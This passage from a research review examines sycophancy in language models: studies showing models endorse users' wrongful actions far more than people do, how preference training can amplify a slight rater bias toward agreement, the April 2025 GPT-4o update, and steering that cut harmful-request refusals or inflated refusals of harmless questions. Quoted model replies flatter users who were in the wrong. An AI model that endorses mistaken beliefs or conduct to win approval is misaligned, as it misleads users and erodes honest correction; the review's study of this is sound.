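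On the same small Llama model, Wang and colleagues imposed the right emotion 91% of the time, while Bollepally and colleagues' probe detected it 64% of the time. These results don't establish that imposing an emotion is easier than detecting one, because the tasks differ too much. One study used six basic emotions, and the other used ten that included near-synonyms. Detecting empathy was easier than steering with it in two of Cadile's three models, but I wouldn't generalise from that. Pushing a model towards an obvious emotion seems easy, but changing one part of an empathetic reply while leaving the rest alone is harder.

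### Arousal and sycophancy

Steering a model along an emotional direction can also affect whether it agrees with the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 27 emotions in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* and reduced them to the two dimensions psychologists often use, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated it is). The emotions formed a rough circle, as in a well-known psychological model. Sun and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers independently found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

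Steering towards higher arousal made replies more sycophantic on three benchmarks, and steering towards lower arousal made them less so. Steering in random directions had little effect. At the strongest settings, raising arousal also cut refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. Lowering it raised refusals on OKTest, whose questions are harmless but contain alarming words, from 20% to 86%.

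Sun and colleagues explain the refusals by vocabulary. Words that begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", and words that begin a compliant answer, such as "sure" and "here", lie in different regions of the two dimensions, so steering makes one set more likely and the other less likely. If sycophancy works similarly, arousal controls a general tendency to agree and comply, and lowering arousal to stop a model endorsing false beliefs would also make it less likely to answer ordinary questions.

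A gentle reply to someone in mourning is warm and pleasant but calm, so it would fall towards the low-arousal end, where these models were less sycophantic. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a consoling tone alone makes a model accept the story about the flu shot.

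## Why people's ratings favour validating replies

A consoling tone doesn't seem to make a model accept a false belief, but training it on people's preferences might. The effect depends on which replies raters and users prefer in personal conversations. Crowdworkers' generous empathy scores wouldn't matter much by themselves, because raising every reply's score doesn't favour any particular reply. Training on ratings would teach a model to agree with people only if they rated replies that took their side more highly than other replies.

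In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people's ratings favour validating replies. They first measured how often models tell users that they acted rightly, and then how people respond to hearing it. The researchers often call such replies "validating", but most of them endorse what the user did.

### How often models endorse what users did

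The first part covered 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its three main figures (49%, 51% and 47%) are easy to confuse because each has a different denominator.

| Messages | Replies that count | People's endorsement | Models' endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | Those that explicitly endorse or reject the user's action | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to the top comment | All, since the model had to give a verdict | 0% | 51% |
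| 6,560 statements that mention a harmful act | Those that explicitly endorse or reject the act | Not measured | 47% |

On the advice requests, models endorsed users' actions 87% of the time, compared with 39% for people. The paper reports this as 48% more, and its abstract summarises the overall result as "49% more often", but the 48 is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often.

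Most replies count towards neither figure because they took no explicit stand. The paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives counts for each model, from which rates across all replies can be calculated. On average, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action in 25% of their replies, compared with 12% for people. They explicitly rejected it in 3%, compared with 19% for people. So the models' lower rate of rejection set them apart from people at least as much as their higher rate of endorsement.

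The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the top comment had decided against the poster, so people's endorsement rate is zero. The models could answer only with a verdict for or against the poster. When the researchers let them answer freely, 56% of the replies that took a stand endorsed the poster.

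The harmful statements were single sentences from an advice forum, such as "I get a little drunk before I see her, I have to." Endorsement ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates again count only replies that took a stand. Across all replies, the average endorsement rate was about 10%. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on the 502 of its more than 6,400 replies that took a stand.

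These lower figures may leave out a good deal of endorsement. A model that helps someone carry out a bad plan without comment has arguably endorsed it, but Cheng and colleagues excluded such replies because human annotators couldn't reliably tell them from neutral ones.

### Rubbish in a tree

A reply can endorse what someone did without sounding like flattery. In one of the Reddit posts, the writer couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top commenter replied that the park deliberately had no bins because it expected visitors to take their rubbish home, and that bins can attract vermin.

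GPT-4o's reply cleared the writer of fault. "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", it said, and it called the park's lack of bins unfortunate because people typically expect them there. The reply praises what the writer meant to do instead of judging what the writer did. It also shifts the blame from the visitors to the park with a general claim that few readers would question, and this part reads as a fair-minded remark about parks.

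The reply would probably score close to zero on EPITOME, because it names no feeling and expresses no concern. Claude's reply to a user who had fallen for a younger colleague with a pregnant girlfriend began "I can hear your pain" and told the user that keeping a distance showed integrity. A developer who searched for gushing language would find this second reply but miss the first.

### Three experiments on hearing that you were right

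The second part of Cheng and colleagues' paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one conflict, a man spent Christmas at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier, and told his family there that his wife was six weeks pregnant. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four conflicts, and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or condemned the poster's conduct. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend. In the second (801 people), participants read only machine-like replies and were told that either a person or an AI had written them.

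In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to regard the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic.

Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, which combined apologising, doing something to improve matters, and changing something about themselves. The remaining questions were about the reply or chatbot. The table shows how much endorsement changed the ratings compared with condemnation, on scales of about seven points:

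| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

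All these differences were statistically significant. The effects on participants' views of themselves were smallest for their own conflicts, presumably because they knew more about those than a chatbot could tell them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received condemning replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies.

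People rated the reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much either way. This fits the earlier evidence that people like the same text less when it is labelled as AI-written. It also suggests that the label does little to protect people from being swayed by a bad verdict.

The last four rows of the table matter most for training. The quality gain in the live chats was modest, at 0.46 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), but even a weak preference can push a model in one direction if it is consistent.

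### Do people reward agreement or punish disagreement?

These experiments can't show why people rated validating replies higher, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The chatbot they call non-sycophantic treated the user as being in the wrong whatever the user described, so some participants may have marked it down for being unfair.

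Some of the written condemnations were also unkind. The machine-like reply about the pregnancy called the man's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity was why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly version also told him he was wrong, but ended by saying he would handle things better next time.

In the machine-like style, endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points. In the friendly style, the preprint's estimate of the change was −0.02. The gains in quality and in willingness to return also looked smaller with a friendly tone, but only the result for integrity remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to help, since a friendly endorsement distorts people's judgement as much as a cold one. That seems right about endorsement, but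 the same result suggests that a kind tone could reduce how much honesty lowers a reply's ratings, and the friendly criticism changed people's minds about as well as the harsh criticism did.

Two later studies used milder comparisons. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic version of GPT-4o or a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. People rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73), but not reliably higher for information and practical advice. So people prefer agreement even when the alternative is neutral.

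This comparison doesn't separate validation from endorsement, though. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral chatbot by using a second model call to remove both validating and affirming language. The neutral chatbot may therefore have scored lower for emotional support partly because it lacked sympathy, which an honest reply could have included.

The harm to people's judgement also looks less certain when the comparison is a neutral chatbot. In a study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise, so the two results don't contradict each other, but part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the condemnation.

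*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no added instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the version with no added instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written.

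Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small gains could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that people mark a model down for disagreeing more than they mark it up for flattery beyond what they already get. Lower ratings for disagreement would be enough to discourage corrections.

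### Why sycophancy escapes a rating system

Users who recognise a biased reply can mark it down, which gives developers a record of the problem. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic chatbot with words such as "objective", "fair" and "honest". In the live chats, according to the preprint, 7% of participants' written reflections on the sycophantic chatbot mentioned objectivity or lack of bias, compared with 8% for the other chatbot. These percentages are weak evidence that participants found the two equally objective, because both are small and nobody asked about objectivity directly. Still, they give no sign that participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as biased.

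Scores don't record the reasons behind them. A reply might get 6 out of 7 because it made a good point about the quarrel or because it took the user's side and seemed impartial, and collecting more scores wouldn't show which. In the second experiment, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also swayed more by its endorsement, so people may be most likely to mistake endorsement for impartiality when the reply does the most harm.

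Problem-solving tasks show a similar pattern. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 novices use a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one for technical tasks, and 12 of them noticed no difference. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the paper reports that the participant kept the theory and gave the chatbot a low reliability rating as a result. A developer who saw only that rating would conclude that the chatbot had made an error.

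People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. Raters may therefore notice agreement but not regard it as a fault, or may not think about it until asked. Asking "Did it agree with you uncritically?" as well as "How good was the reply?" would reveal some of the sycophancy that is hidden in an overall score. The developer would still have to decide how much approval to give up for less uncritical agreement.

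### Who was actually in the right?

The top Reddit comment reflects the norms of one mostly American forum, whose members can be brutal, rather than moral truth. When a model's verdict differs, the model's may be the better one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

The 51% could also reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism, since a model that tossed a coin would side with half the posters. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng also worked on and that Naveed and Fain describe, has a better test for favouritism. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view, and counts how often a model tells both that they aren't at fault. According to *When the market asks no price*, models did so in 48% of cases, while independent coin tosses would produce this result in 25%. Some quarrels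 are nobody's fault, but a model that clears both sides this often clearly tends to favour whoever is speaking.

Any adviser who hears only one side can be misled, but the Reddit commenters had the same one-sided posts, and an adviser can ask what the other person would say. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages.

Participants trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies higher when it approved of their conduct in a quarrel. The experiment assigned approval at random, so these preferences can't be explained by approval going to the participants who were right.

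### Comfort before correction

Someone in distress may need comfort before they can take in a correction, and some users defend ChatGPT's agreeableness for this reason. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people compared this agreeableness to established psychotherapy techniques. But about 9% of the discussions it examined expressed serious concerns, for instance that constant approval encourages people to cut off friends and family.

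Both groups may be right, because they may be thinking of different behaviours. *Characterizing the spiral*, which is about delusions associated with AI, points out that people use "sycophancy" for validating a belief, elaborating on it, being effusive and mirroring emotions. A reply can comfort the grieving user without agreeing that the shot killed their grandmother, and agreeing could even add to the user's guilt.

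The argument for comforting people first is therefore a good reason to delay a correction, but not to endorse the mistake. It also assumes that the correction eventually comes. If users rate each reply as it arrives, they may rate the comforting reply highly and the later correction poorly, even when comfort followed by correction was the right way to handle the conversation.

### Whether approval lasts

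People might like agreement at first and think less of it later. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. The researchers chose topics where the user's plan was questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Throughout the three weeks, participants found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the other versions, and felt more inclined to act on its advice, which was also more self-focused. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Users' ratings of the chatbot would not reflect this lower satisfaction, since users have no reason to connect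 it with the chatbot.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, so its advantage was in perceived empathy.

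Three weeks of approval doesn't show what participants would think of a particular reply after acting on it, because nobody asked them. There is some reason to expect that their judgement would change, since Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. Researchers could test this by having people rate advice about a quarrel straight after the conversation and again a month later, once they have heard the other person's side.

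## How preference training turns ratings into validation

Even if raters prefer replies that take the user's side only 60% of the time, a model trained on their choices can end up taking the user's side almost always. This is because the training rewards high scores and gives no credit for reproducing the raters' mixed opinions.

### From comparisons to a new model

Preference-based training usually starts after supervised fine-tuning. Developers have the fine-tuned model write two or more replies to each of many messages, ask raters which they prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

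The last step needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only on replies similar to those that raters compared, and a language model that chased the score without limit could drift into odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each message, the training tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

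Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing reply y, and p(y) is the new probability. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β allows large changes.

If nothing else constrained the training, the best possible result would be

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

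where r(y) is the reply's reward, and Z is the total of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their β is the inverse of the one here, so it rises with the pressure to score well.)

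### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a model answers the message about the flu shot only with Reply 1, which corrects the false belief, or Reply 2, which endorses it. It starts by writing each half of the time. Raters prefer Reply 2 in 60% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Dividing one reply's new probability by the other's removes Z and leaves the odds of endorsement:

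p(endorse)/p(correct) = exp(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model endorses the belief 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, or 98%. Users would then see the correction in about one reply out of 59, although four in ten raters preferred it.

The raters' preference is equally slight in all three cases. As β falls, even a small gain in reward justifies producing the lower-scoring reply less and less often.

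The result also depends on how often the starting model endorsed the belief:

| Endorsement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model already confident of the facts has little sycophancy for training to amplify. This holds in the bottom row when training is gentle, but strong enough training can make even a rare reply common.

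A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several replies and sending only the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N sampling. Suppose each reply is equally likely to be an endorsement or a correction, and endorsements always score higher. With four candidates, users would see an endorsement 94% of the time, because a correction would be sent only if all four were corrections. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, since only the order of the scores affects which reply is sent.

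### What the formula leaves out

Shapira and colleagues point out that the formula assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, while real developers have limited data and computing power. The model may stop well short of 98%. It may also exploit errors in the reward model and change in ways the formula doesn't predict. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

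Real models also have far more than two replies to choose from, so comparing average rewards can wrongly predict which kind of reply training will favour. Suppose the model sends a correction half of the time and otherwise picks equally from ten endorsing replies. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which accuses the clinic of murder, only 1% of the time. The tenth reply pulls the endorsing replies' average reward about 0.09 below the correction's. Yet with β = 0.1, training discards the accusation, keeps the other nine, and raises endorsement to 98%. Shapira and colleagues show that average rewards determine the direction of change only when the training pressure is weak.

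### Do people's choices favour agreement?

The worked example assumed a 60% preference for endorsement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma (not the Sharma who developed EPITOME), Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a preference in HH-RLHF, one of the company's datasets of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and then predicted the raters' choices from those features.

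Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Training can greatly amplify an effect of that size. In the ideal case, with β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either of two replies, a 56% preference among raters would become a 92% chance that the model gives the preferred reply.

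Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but the endorsement still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% may therefore be due as much to the bare corrections being terse as to the endorsements agreeing with the user. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so resentment at being corrected can't explain their mistakes.

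Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, the paper that introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, studied personal advice. They compared eight models' answers to 3,027 questions with answers that people had written:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
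| Accepting the user's premises | 90% | 60% |

ELEPHANT counts all of these as social sycophancy, meaning that the reply protects the user's self-image too much. In this report's terms, the top row is mostly validation. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o tells a user that it is "completely understandable to feel anxious" about an unanswered text, without endorsing any belief about why the other person hasn't replied. Accepting premises comes closest to endorsement. Models did this more than people, but people also did it in most of their answers.

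In the 1,404 advice queries that Cheng and colleagues took from preference datasets, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but did not accept the user's premises more often. Training on these preferences would teach a model to sound gentler and more tentative, but would not directly teach it to agree with a user's claim that a flu shot caused flu.

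*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. An LLM judge graded how far each reply agreed with the user's claims in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects people's votes on replies to their own messages, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

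| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. So 60% is a realistic figure for how often raters prefer agreement in general. But much of this agreement was appropriate, since raters also preferred it when the user had made a correct factual claim.

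When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters' preferences differed across the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. A general human preference for false agreement can't explain all three results.

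Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own messages will favour agreement more than strangers would, because they hold the misconceptions in those messages. Chatbot Arena's result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions. A fair test would have the writer of a message and a group of strangers rate the same replies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on data in which agreement is usually right may still learn that agreeing is rewarded in general. It could then agree with users who are wrong.

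### What happens when a model pursues the scores

Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

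They then used best-of-N sampling with a model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Choosing from more candidates made sycophantic replies more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common where correction had scored higher. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because only the number of candidates changed while the model and prompts stayed the same. It doesn't show that the reward models' bias came from human raters, and the prompts were quiz questions, which carry less emotional pressure than a message about a bereavement.

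Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects with Claude 2's reward model. Using the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, which were adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both fell further when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversations that the reward model scored. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating users' mistakes became more common. The same reward model can evidently increase or reduce a behaviour, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method.

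Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled training experiment with an LLM judge instead of human raters. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

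The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B to score well on each value's rubric, and other copies to score well on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained against them. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. By the end, it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

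Only the reward differed within each pair, so this comparison isolates its effect. But the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. For empathy, training in either direction produced more inappropriate agreement than a neutral rubric did. A three-point gap is also far from the near-uniform behaviour in the worked example, so the ideal formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a short training run.

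Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep endorsement at its starting rate of 50%, and a larger penalty would be needed to lower it. They prove that the correction prevents endorsement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The correction would also require a detector that can tell sympathy from soft agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that detector's errors.

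### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

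OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

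According to the same account, OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

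OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the primary signal gives a correcting reply a lead of 0.3, and thumbs-up data give an endorsing reply a lead of 0.4. If the thumbs-up data count for half as much as the primary signal, the correction leads by 0.1 overall. If they count equally, the endorsement leads by 0.1. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply, with β = 0.1, the ideal formula gives a 27% chance of endorsement in the first case and 73% in the second. A change in weighting can therefore reverse a model's behaviour without any change in what users like.

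Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a riskier signal than comparisons by hired raters. The user wrote the message, may believe the mistakes in it, and usually sees no other reply to compare with the one being rated. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions to the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called including thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

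OpenAI's tests before the launch failed to stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if its fault was that it pleased them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

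The episode is the best-known case of user approval apparently making a deployed model more sycophantic, but the effect of that approval wasn't isolated. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Users' preferences can also affect a model through the company's product decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and moved to retire its older models, many users objected. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* describes their dismay at GPT-5's cold manner and short answers after the lavish praise they were used to from GPT-4o. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (statement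 reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI then announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports. The changes included phrases such as "good question" and "great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

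Tangermann's headline equates the extra warmth with extra sycophancy, while OpenAI's statement treats the two as separate. A response can be warm without being sycophantic, but "great start" is a judgement of the user's work, and it becomes flattery if the start was poor. The complaints show that a company that removes excessive praise may face pressure to restore some of it, but they don't show what most users wanted, since people who were content with GPT-5 had less reason to write.

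### What models learn before preference training

Sycophancy can also come from the earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage. They used benchmarks for giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with the user's stated opinions, and social sycophancy as ELEPHANT defines it. Each cell gives the score after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference-based training:

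| Model | Giving up correct answers | Agreeing with opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% → 53% → 48% | 71% → 92% → 92% | 41% → 77% → 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78% → 61% → 64% | 72% → 80% → 82% | 53% → 84% → 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59% → 51% → 45% | 72% → 85% → 92% | 48% → 75% → 74% |

Preference-based training raised the social sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of fine-tuning.

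After pretraining alone, models sided with the user's opinion over 70% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. This may be because ordinary text that follows a strongly stated opinion often agrees with it. The models also tended to accept users' premises from the start, whereas emotional validation and indirect language rose sharply during fine-tuning. Part of the apparent growth in sycophancy in the last column therefore comes from models learning to sound kind.

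Human preferences may still have shaped the fine-tuning stage. Developers often have stronger models write the example replies, and those models have usually gone through preference-based training. A small model that imitates them can learn to favour agreement without being trained on any human comparisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. Their results therefore count against the claim that the preference stage adds most of the sycophancy in these three models, but not against the claim that people's preferences are an important source of it.

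Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a direction in each model's hidden states that stood for agreeing with the user. In two of the three model families, fine-tuning data scored about as high on average as preference data, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But the number of examples doesn't measure their influence, because a comparison teaches a model what to avoid as well as what to produce. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many named individuals and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly represent a cheerful, personal style. In all three families, the replies that raters or judges had chosen scored higher than the rejected ones, and preference-based training would amplify that difference.

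Other influences act after training. OpenAI expected its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt to undo much of the harm before the company restored the old version, so instructions can evidently matter. Personal information can matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Each model was the same with and without the profile, so training can't explain the rise within each model, but it may explain why some models were much more sensitive than others.

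None of these studies isolates the effect of human ratings on a trained model. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after a whole training stage, which changes much more than how much agreement is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only the reward, but it came from a judge's rubric. A decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same messages and replies. One copy would learn from people's real choices, and the other from choices rebalanced so that endorsement gives a reply no advantage.

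## What training for warmth does to accuracy

An experiment with this paired design exists for tone, though not for people's choices. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots.)

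### Teaching a model to sound warm

The training data came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then donated. The researchers took 1,617 of them, containing 3,667 replies, with equal shares of factual questions, creative requests, technical requests, requests for advice, refusals and everything else. GPT-4o rewrote every reply as if the user's closest friend had written it. The researchers instructed it to show empathy, offer reassurance, validate feelings and use the word "we", while leaving all the facts unchanged.

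Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o then learned to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning. Human raters found the retrained models warmer. The models also scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which checked whether a text was more probable after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". The models learned several habits at once, including validation, so the experiment can't show the effect of a friendly tone alone.

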